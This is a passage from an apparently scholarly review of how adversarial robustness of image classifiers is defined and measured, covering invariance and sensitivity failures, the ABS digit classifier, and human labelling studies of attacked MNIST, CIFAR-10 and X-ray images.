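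They also compare the definitions on a simple problem that can be analysed exactly. Each input is a string of random bits, and a rule returns "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule checks five bits, and a learned rule checks the same five and 95 others. On average, about 50 of the learned rule's 100 bits start at 0, and an attacker has to flip all of them to change its answer from "no" to "yes". But the attacker has to flip only about 2.5 bits to make the learned rule wrong, because once the true rule's five bits are all 1, the true answer is "yes" and the learned rule still returns "no". Prediction change therefore makes the learned rule look about twenty times as robust as the error-region definition does, and the corrupted-instance definition also gives a figure close to 50. A score that ignores the true label of the altered input can overstate a classifier's robustness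 as well as understate it.

### The assumption behind the original label

All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original image and every image within the budget has the same true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity", an assumption that Golan and colleagues questioned. Croce and colleagues use budgets from earlier work, chosen so that the true label "should stay the same".

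This view relies on what Goodfellow and colleagues call "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points", which takes the place of a human labeller in adversarial training. It lets a computer grade millions of altered images that nobody has looked at, and the grades are right as long as the copied labels are.

Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the smallest change that would give an image x a different true label. The label copied from the original image is certain to be right only for budgets below ε*(x). This value varies between images, since a 3 written almost like a 5 needs less new ink to become a 5 than a tidy 3 does. With a single budget for a whole dataset, the copied labels are therefore certain to be right only if the budget is below the smallest ε*(x) in the dataset.

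Above that point, even a classifier that always agreed with people would have a nonzero robust error. If a tenth of the images could become something else within the budget, its robust accuracy could be at most 90%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a small study that people would score about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images at the standard budget. Adversarial training on the same formula also rewards a network for calling the new 5 a 3, which is an invariance failure.

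The assumption that every changed answer is a failure breaks down completely at an L∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every image can then become the same uniform grey, and the classifier can give that grey only one label. Its robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of the most common class, which is about a tenth in MNIST. The assumption is safe at a budget of 1/255. Many MNIST studies use a budget of 0.3, which lies between these two, and deciding whether it is too large requires human labels.

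A better distance would help, but it could not remove the problem entirely. Suppose that, under some distance, every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A classifier that returned the label of the nearest known example would then never make a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

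### The security argument

Someone who accepts all this can still defend the original label by pointing to what attackers want. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models an attack as a game in which the defender's payoff is the classifier's accuracy on attacked images and the attacker's is one minus that accuracy. No third party's opinion of the image affects either payoff. For example, a thief who wants a payment system to record 5,000 instead of 3,000 succeeds when it does.

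The argument is strong when the image records something that happened earlier. Suppose a doctor writes a 3 for the number of tablets on a form, a clinic scans it, and someone alters the file before a computer reads it. The right answer is still 3, because that is what the doctor prescribed, so the corrupted-instance definition fits this case. If the altered digit also looks like a 5 to the pharmacist who checks it, the attack is more dangerous, because the pharmacist, who might have caught the error, now makes it too.

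A classifier may also be able to meet this standard. In a scan made only of pure black and pure white pixels, no L∞ change below 0.5 can carry a pixel past the halfway point, so rounding every pixel restores the original exactly. A classifier that rounds first could still return 3 for an altered 3, even if people saw a 5. But an attacker may produce a file identical to one that a real 5 could have produced, and any classifier that labels the real 5 correctly must then get the altered 3 wrong. In that case, only a safeguard outside the classifier can help, such as a digital signature that exposes any change to the file.

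The argument fails when the classifier is supposed to read the altered image. Suppose someone writes a 3 on a cheque, decides to pay more, and honestly changes the digit to a 5 before handing it over. A bank's classifier that returns 5 is right, but a score based on the old 3 would mark it wrong. The error-region definition fits this case. A forged 5 could match this one pixel for pixel, and the classifier cannot see who changed the digit or when.

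Forgery falls between the two. A forger who turns a 3 into a convincing 5 cheats the account holder, but the classifier reads the cheque as a bank teller would. Gilmer and colleagues note that a bank will reverse a transaction sooner if a teller compares it with the stored image and finds that they don't match. They suggest that traditional forgery may therefore appeal more to a criminal than an image that fools only the classifier. If so, criminals are more likely to use cheques that people also misread, and a more robust digit classifier would do little to stop them.

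### What real attackers need

Gilmer and colleagues examine the security argument more closely than its supporters usually do, by asking which real attackers would accept the formula's rules. Under these rules, which they found in well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it only within a fixed distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a compelling example.

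Some attackers can do more than make small changes to an image. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can build an image from scratch. In a common example about self-driving cars, the attacker subtly alters a stop sign, but knocking the sign over is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

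Both the streamer and the spammer need their content to survive the alteration. A spam image that people can no longer read as an advertisement has failed, even if it gets past the filter. These threat models are therefore a reason not to count a 3 altered into a 5 as a successful attack. They also permit much larger changes than the usual budgets do, as long as people can still recognise the content.

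Gilmer and colleagues attacked the Madry network for MNIST by freely changing every pixel more than two steps from a bright one. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line at a random angle across the image, needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Neither attack stays within the network's L∞ budget of 0.3. Widening the budget to include the background changes would not help, because a budget that large would also include real digits of other classes. A budget small enough to preserve labels therefore excludes some attacked images that people would still easily label correctly.

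They add that an attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make more errors on unaltered images than ordinary networks do, so they are weaker against this attacker. *VanillaBench* finds that the gap has narrowed in recent models but is still substantial, especially on harder datasets.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, takes a partly different view in it. He argues that an ordinary test set does not reflect the conditions of use either, and that for security it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He would choose between classifiers by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison in the paper, a network trained to resist bounded attacks was worth using over an undefended one only if such attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

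## The view that meaningful attack images are only half of the test

Both views described so far concern images on which the classifier changed its answer, and they differ on whether that change was a mistake. Neither covers images on which the classifier should have changed its answer but didn't. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) treat these as a separate kind of failure in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. The same five researchers developed the argument in the later paper by Tramèr and colleagues.

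If every successful attack on ABS produces a digit that people would also hesitate over, then ABS changes its answer only where people do, or nearly do. It may still miss many of the changes that people see. An extreme example is a classifier that returns 3 for every image. No attack can change its answer, so it has no meaningless attack images, but it also misses every 3 that turns into a 5.

Schott and colleagues would not count that classifier as a solution, because their test also requires 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. But the unaltered digits come from the same narrow collection as the training digits, so a classifier can label them almost perfectly and still miss changes that MNIST does not contain.

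### Defining the two failures

Write f(x) for the classifier's answer and O(x) for the label people give. If people see no digit at all, O(x) takes the special value ⊥. Let x be an unaltered image that the classifier labels correctly, and let x* be an altered version of it. With a perturbation budget of ε, x* is an invariance failure if

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥, and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

It is a sensitivity failure if

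f(x*) ≠ f(x), O(x*) = O(x), and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

The condition O(x*) ≠ ⊥ excludes digits that the attacker has scrambled so badly that no label would be right. Without the budget, an attacker could replace a 3 with any real 8 that the classifier already mislabels as a 3, and this ordinary mistake would count as an attack.

Jacobsen and colleagues include the condition O(x*) = O(x) in their definition of a sensitivity failure. Tramèr and colleagues leave it out of theirs, as most of the field does, and instead state it as an assumption about the budget. Their argument is about what happens when that assumption is false.

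Jacobsen and colleagues use an artificial task to show that a test for one kind of failure can miss the other. The classifier must identify which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and share a centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier calculates the point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates and compares this distance with a threshold between 1 and 1.3. The ten missing coordinates usually contribute little to the distance, so the classifier is right on nearly 100% of test points.

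An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere so that more of its length lies in the ten hidden coordinates. The point is still on the outer sphere, but the classifier places it on the inner one, which is a sensitivity failure. The attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and stretch only its hidden coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere. The classifier measures the same length, so its answer doesn't change, which is an invariance failure.

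Points that stay on the inner sphere never cause an error, because their measured length cannot exceed 1. Someone who searched only those points for sensitivity failures would therefore find none, and might conclude that the classifier was perfect.

### Why a budget cannot prevent both failures

A perturbation budget relies on a distance between images. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if any image x is closer to every image x₁ with the same human label than to any image x₂ with a different one:

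dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

A single exception makes the distance misaligned. The goldfinch photograph is one for L2, because adding noise leaves the bird recognizable, while an equally large change turns it into a pineapple.

Let x be an image of a 3, and let x₂ be the nearest image that people would label differently, in this case as a 5. The distance from x to x₂ is ε*(x), the smallest change that alters the true label. If the distance measure is misaligned around x, some image x₁ that people still call a 3 lies further from x than x₂ does. If researchers set the budget below ε*(x), the robust error doesn't cover x₁, so a classifier with a perfect score may still get x₁ wrong. If they set it above ε*(x), a classifier needs to label x₂ as a 3 to get a perfect score, although people see a 5.

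The two outcomes are not equally bad. A small budget allows a sensitivity failure, but a large one forces an invariance failure in any classifier with zero robust error. A classifier that always gave the same label as people would avoid both failures, whatever its robust error, so the argument does not show that every classifier must fail.

An aligned distance would solve the problem, but it would also make a nearest-example classifier perfect, so constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. In their proof, which they number Lemma 4, Tramèr and colleagues need only one stored example of each digit, ten images in all. The proof also runs the other way. Anyone with a perfect classifier f can set

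dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise

and this distance is aligned. Such a distance would not help to build a classifier, of course, since it already contains one.

The lemma is relevant to ABS as well as to the budgets, because the ABS score is based on L2 distance. The flexible decoders help, but ABS still gives an error of a given size the same weight in every pixel, whether that pixel closes the loop of a digit or only thickens a stroke.

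### How the images were made and who labelled them

Tramèr and colleagues wanted images that people would assign to a new class, regardless of how any classifier labeled them. Because human labels are expensive, they made one set of images without using any of the classifiers, then tested all the classifiers on it.

For the L0 images, a program started from a random MNIST test digit and searched the training images of other digits, leaving out the 20% least typical. It rotated, shifted, sheared and resized these images by small amounts, which were assumed not to alter which digit people see, and chose the version that differed from the starting digit in the fewest pixels. Using that whole version would have changed more pixels than necessary, so the program grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried every combination of clusters. In one example, changing one of the three clusters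 was enough to turn an 8 into a 3.

The program chose among the combinations using a generative model that scored each candidate by its class-conditional likelihood, the same kind of quantity that ABS estimates. This step halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differed from their originals in an average of 25.9 of 784 pixels.

The L∞ procedure was simpler. The program shifted each pixel's value towards that of a similar image of another digit, by at most 0.3 in one set and 0.4 in another. It paired digits that blend convincingly, such as a 1 with a 7 or a 4. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand to look like other digits, using an image editor that enforced the limit on pixel changes.

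Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered and half chosen at random from the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered image as successful if at least 70% of its labellers agreed on the same new digit. The unaltered digits served as a check on the labellers, and 98 of the 100 received the same label from everyone.

| Altered images | Share on which people changed their label |
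|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a budget of 0.4, a person with an image editor could turn most digits into other digits, while the program did so for about a third. The automatic figures therefore reflect the program's ability more than how many digits could change within the budget.

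The 70% rule probably does not apply to the automatic L0 and L∞ 0.3 figures. Jacobsen and colleagues give the same 55% and 21% in a table, but they write in the text that 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for only 48 of the 100 L0 images and 14 of the 100 L∞ images. The later text has 55 instead of the earlier 48, which makes its L0 counts add up to more than 100. The 55 and 21 most likely include every image whose most common label was new, even if fewer than 70% of people chose it.

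The number of labels per image also limits what the figures can show. Forty people each labelled 50 altered digits, giving 2,000 labels, and the three automatic sets alone contain 300 images. If the same 40 people labelled all the sets, each altered image received, on average, at most about seven labels. A few different answers could then decide whether an image counted as changed.

### How often the classifiers agreed with the new labels

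Tramèr and colleagues next ran six classifiers on the automatically generated images whose most common human label differed from the original. The first three columns of figures give the share of these images on which each classifier's label matched the most common human label. The last column gives ordinary robust accuracy, scored against the original label, when an attacker may change up to 25 pixels.

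| Classifier | L0 images | L∞ 0.3 images | L∞ 0.4 images | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% | 0% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% | 43% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% | 63% |
| Network designed to resist L0 attacks | 38% | 19% | 27% | 45% |
| Network trained on L∞ attacks | 56% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Network trained on L2 attacks | 27% | 5% | 19% | 40% |

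All six classifiers label about 99% of unaltered digits correctly. On the altered digits, every robust classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Binary ABS has the highest robust accuracy in the last column, yet it missed more than half of the L0 changes that people saw. But robustness and disagreement with people are only loosely related. The network trained on L∞ attacks has no robustness to L0 attacks, yet it agreed with people less often than ABS did on the L0 images. Some of the altered images also lie outside the budget that a given defence was built for, so disagreement with people on those images does not refute its designers' claims.

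The sets are small. The percentages fit whole numbers of images out of 55, 21 and 37, which are the numbers of images whose labels people changed. On the L∞ 0.3 images, the undefended network and ABS differ by 4 images (7 against 3), which could easily be chance. On each of the other two sets the gap is about 12 images, which is harder to attribute to chance.

A larger worry is that the comparison depends on the choice of undefended network. In the paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images, slightly below the 58% for ABS. Tramèr and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, and reported 80% agreement. The L0 figures for the other classifiers are the same in both papers. The results show that ABS missed 42% of the changes in the L0 set and more than 80% in each L∞ set, but they do not establish that ABS is generally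 worse than ordinary networks at following changes that people see.

Tramèr and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison, in which they trained one network design against L∞ attacks with budgets between 0 and 0.4. As the training budget grew, the networks agreed with people less often on the L∞ images. Even a network trained at the smaller budget of 0.2 missed more of the changes that people saw at 0.3 and above than an undefended network did, although it kept only 6% accuracy against attacks at 0.3. This comparison isolates the effect of training on attacked images, which ABS does not use, so it cannot explain the ABS results.

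### Why Binary ABS missed nearly every L∞ change

Binary ABS agreed with people on none of the 21 images at L∞ 0.3 and on 3 of the 37 at 0.4. This is because it first rounds each pixel to black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding undoes a change of 0.4 before the ten autoencoders receive the image.

People see the image before rounding, so they can clearly see a stroke at 40% brightness on a black background. Jacobsen and colleagues built pairs of images that show different digits, such as a 1 and a 4, but become identical once every pixel is rounded. A classifier that works on the rounded image can't label both correctly, however well it has learned what a 4 looks like.

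The same step accounts for much of the robustness that made Binary ABS look strong. In the tests by Schott and colleagues, an ordinary network had 0% accuracy under L∞ attacks of 0.3. Rounding its inputs, in training and in use, raised its accuracy to 64%, compared with 77% for Binary ABS. Grey pixels at the edges of strokes can still cross the cut-off. This probably explains why neither rounded classifier was fully protected, and perhaps why Binary ABS classified three images correctly at 0.4.

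Plain ABS does not round, but its score can similarly delay a change of label. If each decoder can draw its own digit exactly, a 3 and a 5 tie halfway between the two drawings. If every differing pixel is black in one drawing and white in the other, moving those pixels by 0.4 from the 3 towards the 5 is not enough, and ABS still returns 3. People need not switch at the same point, because they can recognise a 5 from a faint but continuous stroke. Real decoders are less exact, which may explain the few changes that ABS did follow.

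### A guarantee that people contradict

A certified classifier comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter its answer on certain images. Tramèr and colleagues tested one trained with the method of *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). For 87% of the MNIST test digits, it is proven to return the correct original label after any change within an L∞ budget of 0.4.

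The network returned the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically generated images at 0.4, which included images that people had not relabelled. It agreed with people on only 63% of the 100. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

The proof correctly shows that the network's answer stays the same for every image within the budget. That answer counts as correct because the definition of robust accuracy assigns the original label to all of these images. If the budget exceeds ε*(x) for a certified image x, people would see a different digit in some image within the budget. The proof guarantees that the network will still give that image the original label, which is an invariance failure.

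### How a classifier can ignore the digit and still score well

Accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits does not reveal whether a network ignores visible changes, because the digits are centred, straightened and nearly pure black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an endless supply of such digits might never include images like the ones they made.

They illustrate this with an artificial task. Each input has a feature x₁, equal to +½ or −½, whose sign is the true label. A second feature x₂, equal to +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general, but its sign matches the label 99% of the time in a cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that reads only the sign of x₂ is 99% accurate on this dataset. An attacker who may change each feature by up to 0.99 cannot flip the sign of x₂, so the robust accuracy is also 99%. But changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true label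 while the classifier's answer stays the same. The classifier is then wrong on every altered input that it originally classified correctly.

Their example from MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and an L∞ change of 0.4 barely affects it because most pixels start near 0 or 1. In handwriting generally, pen width would presumably affect the count more than which digit someone wrote.

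Rotating and shifting the training digits should make such shortcuts less useful. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks this way and found that they agreed with people more often on the altered images, although those trained against large L∞ changes still did worse than an undefended network. Training on the altered images themselves is a more direct remedy, but someone has to choose their labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) compared using the starting digit's label with using the label that most of ten people gave, which required those people to classify 500 images.

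Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off to appear in photograph classifiers once these became strongly robust. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested 17 of the most robust classifiers for ImageNet photographs and found no significant relation between accuracy under attack and agreement with people on a set of synthesised pictures. With only 17 classifiers, they could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, and their L∞ budget of 4/255 is about 19 times smaller than the 0.3 common on MNIST. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked directly for changes that a robust photograph classifier ignores, and found some that neither people nor other networks fully ignored.

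### What defenders of ABS can reply

Schott and colleagues claim that when an attack changes the answer of ABS, the image tends to look ambiguous. A counterexample would be an image that changed ABS's answer but gave people no reason to change theirs. The altered digits in the human study were not attacks on ABS. They were images on which people changed their label, and where ABS got them wrong, it had usually kept its original answer. Even if ABS had missed every one of those changes, the images produced by attacks on it would be just as meaningful.

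Defenders can also point out that some of the images were ambiguous. If 70% of people agreed on a new digit for only 14 of the 21 images at L∞ 0.3, people were divided on the other seven. A classifier that keeps the original label on one of those seven gives the same answer as some of the people who looked at it.

These replies defend the claim about the attack images but not the inference from meaningful attack images to human-like vision, because a classifier that changes its label later than people do will also produce attack images that resemble the new digit. Binary ABS may be an example. Its L∞ attack images need strokes of at least 50% brightness, and many people will have changed their label before the strokes are that bright. The L0 results suggest the same. The smallest attacks that Schott and colleagues found on Binary ABS changed a median of 36 pixels, whereas the images on which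 people changed their label needed a median of only 25. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different digits and different searches, but at least part of the apparent robustness of Binary ABS may come from changing its label too late.

ABS without rounding may be too sensitive to some changes to a digit and not sensitive enough to others of the same size. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, attacks adapted to ABS changed its answer on all but 8% of test digits, yet it kept the original label on 18 of the 21 digits that people relabelled at that budget. ABS is too sensitive if people would still read most of the attacked digits correctly, which could be tested by showing them the images. Finding the changes that ABS wrongly ignores requires a separate set of images, like the one Tramèr and colleagues collected, even if one score later combines the two results.

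## What people say when they label attacked images

A labelling study can test both sides' claims about what people see in attack images, but Schott and colleagues report no such study for ABS. The most direct evidence comes from a discriminative network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs.

### The images that fooled a robust network

Their best network kept 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack at the standard L∞ budget of 8/255, about three percentage points more than the previous best, and failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all of these failures, as did GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images as well as text. Each person saw an attacked image, picked one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or higher. They then did the same for the unaltered version.

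Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. One match without high confidence is not enough, because with ten options a labeller will sometimes pick the original label by luck. Under this rule, 1,902 of the images were valid and 727 were invalid.

For about 284 (39%) of the invalid images, most of the people who labeled them made the same mistake as the network. In these images, the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that were not in the original photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. They call the other invalid images ambiguous, meaning that they show no clear object. Schott and colleagues instead use "ambiguous" for a digit that could belong to either of two classes.

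The published averages also show how often a typical person gave the original label in each group.

| Test images after the attack | Number | Share to which the average person gave the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 | Assumed to be 100% |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | About 83% |
| Network wrong, image invalid | 727 | About 14% |

Adding up the rows gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the attacked test set. By this standard, the network's errors were mostly real, since a majority of labelers still saw the original object in 1,902 of the 2,629 images it got wrong. A majority agreed with the network's wrong label on only about 11% of these images. The true share may be somewhat higher, because one confident vote for the original label makes an image valid even if the other two people agreed with the network.

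Many of the invalid images lost their original object without gaining a new one, perhaps because an attacker who accepts any wrong answer can succeed by weakening the original object. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. Menn and colleagues attacked 270 networks using the same photograph, averaged the resulting changes, and showed people only the average. People picked the photograph's class from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The averaged change looked like a negative of the original object, so adding it to the photograph made the object fainter. Attacks on a single network may work differently. Menn and colleagues did not show people the changes from just one network, and another network classified those changes no better than chance.

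### How far the 90% estimate can be trusted

The estimate assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, but nobody checked this. If the attack made some horses look like dogs and the network still returned "horse", those images would be invariance failures, but the estimate would count them as successes for both the network and people. The estimate could therefore be too high.

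Not all of the human errors come from the attack either. The average person gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, which Bartoldson and colleagues describe as 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. People therefore labelled about 89% of the unaltered versions correctly if the 25% means percentage points, or about 85% if it means a relative drop. So about three or four of the 9.5 points between the estimate and 100% reflect photographs that people found hard before the attack. The network labelled 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, so it got about 632 of the 2,629 images wrong without an attack.

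Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. The network then scores 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. This correction can only raise a network's score, because the labellers looked only at images the network got wrong. An attack on a different network would alter the photographs differently, so people would have to label the images again for each network.

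In a separate calculation in the same paper, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and extrapolated the trend. They predict that robust accuracy would level off near the same figure, about 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power, and they attribute this limit to invalid images. The agreement is suggestive, but a network's robust accuracy could exceed people's. The certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested kept returning the original label for digits that people had relabelled, and robust accuracy counts the original label as correct.

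The three labellers knew the images had been attacked, because the page was headed "Guess the perturbed image!" Someone who sees a dog and knows about the attack might guess that the photograph originally showed something else, which would make the count of invalid images too low. The page also showed running scores for correct answers and for agreement with the network, so the labellers could learn as they went. They could not answer that an image showed none of the ten classes. Bartoldson and colleagues list the small number of labellers as a limitation, and put some of the images in an online quiz so that other people could add labels.

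### How the question changes the answer

Pilot work by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that framing matters. GPT-4's accuracy improved by about 5% when they told it that some of the images might have been attacked and explained how an attack could affect them. The main study used a prompt without this warning, and GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the attacked images.

Asking people to judge a proposed label instead of choosing one makes a larger difference. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) attacked an undefended network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and cut its accuracy from 77% to 8%. Five online workers saw each altered photograph with the network's new label and said whether the label was relevant. At least four of the five said yes for 22% of the altered photographs.

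This figure and the 11% from the CIFAR-10 study come from different questions, so comparing them does not show that attacks on undefended networks produce more meaningful images than attacks on robust ones. A photograph of an airliner also shows a wing, so a worker can accept "wing" as relevant and still call the picture an airliner. Workers accepted about 58% of the mistakes that the same network made on unaltered photographs. Some of the labels in the 22% were therefore probably just as relevant before the attack. Stock and Cisse did not ask about the same labels on the unaltered photographs, which would have shown how many.

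The researchers also tried showing workers only the eight parts of the altered image that contributed most to the network's answer. Agreement rose to 31%. Some of the cropped images revealed a real object that supported the label, and others were too unclear to rule it out. The altered photographs and proposed labels had not changed, so the whole increase came from how the researchers presented the images.

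Agreement can be much higher when people must choose between given labels. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018), participants heard about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers and tried to guess its answer for each image. The first experiment used 48 synthetic patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants chose between the network's label and a label drawn at random from the other images. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%.

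This result shows that the patterns look more like their labels than like random alternatives, but it doesn't show that people would call a golden blob a bagel without help. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised most of the images in the ordinary sense. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without seeming to be one. A network has to pick one of its labels, so it cannot make this distinction, and neither could most of their participants.

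They also ran a version that asked only "What is this?" and offered all 48 labels. For 81% of the images, people picked the network's label more often than chance. But with 48 options, random clicking matches the network on about 2% of trials, so an image can pass this test even if most people choose a different label.

The experiment closest to the dispute about ABS used 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered until a network changed its answer. The researchers who made those digits had reported that people still gave them their original labels. Zhou and Firestone removed the original label as an option and asked people which of the other nine digits the network had answered. For 73% of the images, people chose the network's digit more often than chance. This is compatible with the earlier result. People who see a 4 and have to pick something else may choose 7 because the attack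 added a little of a 7, even though none of them would have called the image a 7. Because this forced choice measures people's second choice, it can show that an attack moved an image towards another class, but not that people would relabel the image.

Time limits also affect how people label attacked images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by random patterns that cut short visual processing. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some photographs so that ten networks would choose the wrong class. They first passed the images through a filter that imitates the blurring in the human eye, to make the changes more likely to affect people.

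The changes did influence people's answers, and Menn and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at about 10%. Elsayed and colleagues chose changes of size 32 on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, four times the standard limit for CIFAR-10, but judged that the true class would remain clear to anyone with unlimited time. Their result therefore concerns first impressions, which people can correct. A digit classifier that agreed with people's first impressions might still disagree with the label they would choose after a proper look.

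The experiment had two controls. In one, the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount and kind of clutter the same, but the clutter no longer pointed to the other class. A drop in accuracy that appeared only with the upright version therefore could not come from poor image quality alone. In the other, they showed an object that was neither of the two options, such as an airplane in a session about cats and dogs, and altered the photograph towards one of those options. Both answers were wrong, so the researchers could test whether the change steered people towards a particular class.

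People can also notice an alteration without changing their minds about the object. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people only whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four attacked at L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest changes but detected more than 80% of those at 8/255, the budget Bartoldson and colleagues used.

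Redgrave and Czajka suggest that such changes may be too easy to notice for the attacks to count as fully successful. By that standard, nearly every attack image from ABS would fail, because its changes are clearly visible whether or not they make sense. But noticing a change doesn't show which bird people saw. The comparison with CIFAR-10 is also loose, since the bird photographs were 224 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 images are 32.

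### Cases where people kept the original answer

Some studies collected human labels to confirm that an attack image still belonged to its intended class. Their results suggest how people label images when the classifier has plainly made a mistake.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained an image generator to draw a chosen class, then searched for drawings that the target classifier put in a different class, rather than altering existing images. To keep the drawings in the chosen class, they also required a second classifier to recognise them as that class. Five online workers labelled each drawing, or answered "N/A" if it did not belong to any class, and the majority label counted. As a check, the same procedure gave the correct label for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits.

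In attacks on two certified digit classifiers, workers gave 87% and 89% of the drawings their intended label, although the classifiers had given every drawing a different one. In attacks on other classifiers for digits, house numbers and faces, the rate ranged from 84% to 92%. For the two certified classifiers, workers labeled only 48% and 57% of the drawings meant to be a 1 as a 1, compared with more than 96% for drawings meant to be an 8. Even when the overall rate is high, the intended label may therefore often be wrong for a particular digit and the classifier's label right. The published rates do not separate workers who agreed with the classifier from workers who saw no digit at all.

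In another test, the workers had to spot the synthetic image in a pair. When that image was a drawing that had fooled one of the certified classifiers, they spotted it 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So most people accepted these drawings as the intended digit, even though they could often tell that something was odd about them.

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on medical images in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. Their attack uses a diffusion model to redraw an X-ray, and adjusts the text prompt that steers the model until a disease classifier's output changes. When the classifier only had to detect atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, a clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the attacked images. In a harder version, where the attack had to make the classifier miss every disease an X-ray showed,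 the reading stayed the same for 73.8% of the images.

In the harder version, about a quarter of the attacked images also changed the clinician's reading. The classifier may have been right to change its answer on those images, but the study does not report whether its new answer matched the clinician's. The human evidence seems to come from a single clinician, and Pal and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several radiologists. They also do not report how often the clinician would change a reading when shown the same unaltered X-ray twice, so we cannot tell how much of the 4.1% or the 26.2% came from the attack.

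All of these attacks targeted discriminative classifiers and were designed to keep the original class visible. The low relabelling rates show that they often succeeded, but not how people would label minimal attacks on a generative classifier, where the attacker does not try to protect the original class and the classifier's score may force the image to change towards the new one.

### What agreement with people would look like

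Even if a generative classifier distinguishes digits as people do, we should not expect everyone to give its minimal attack images the new label. These images lie on the classifier's boundary, so if people switch from 3 to 5 at the same point, about half of them should still call such an image a 3.

A simple model makes the prediction clearer. Suppose that people gradually change from 3 to 5 as an attack grows, and that the share who say 5 at an L2 distance d from the original is

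share(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(d − 2)))

Half of these invented people say 5 at a distance of 2. The table shows their answers for three classifiers, which switch at distances of 1, 2 and 3. For each classifier, the three columns of figures describe images at 75%, 100% and 125% of the distance at which it switches.

| Classifier switches at | Three quarters of the way | At the switch | A quarter beyond |
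|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before people) | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2 (with people) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 3 (after people) | 73% | 98% | 100% |

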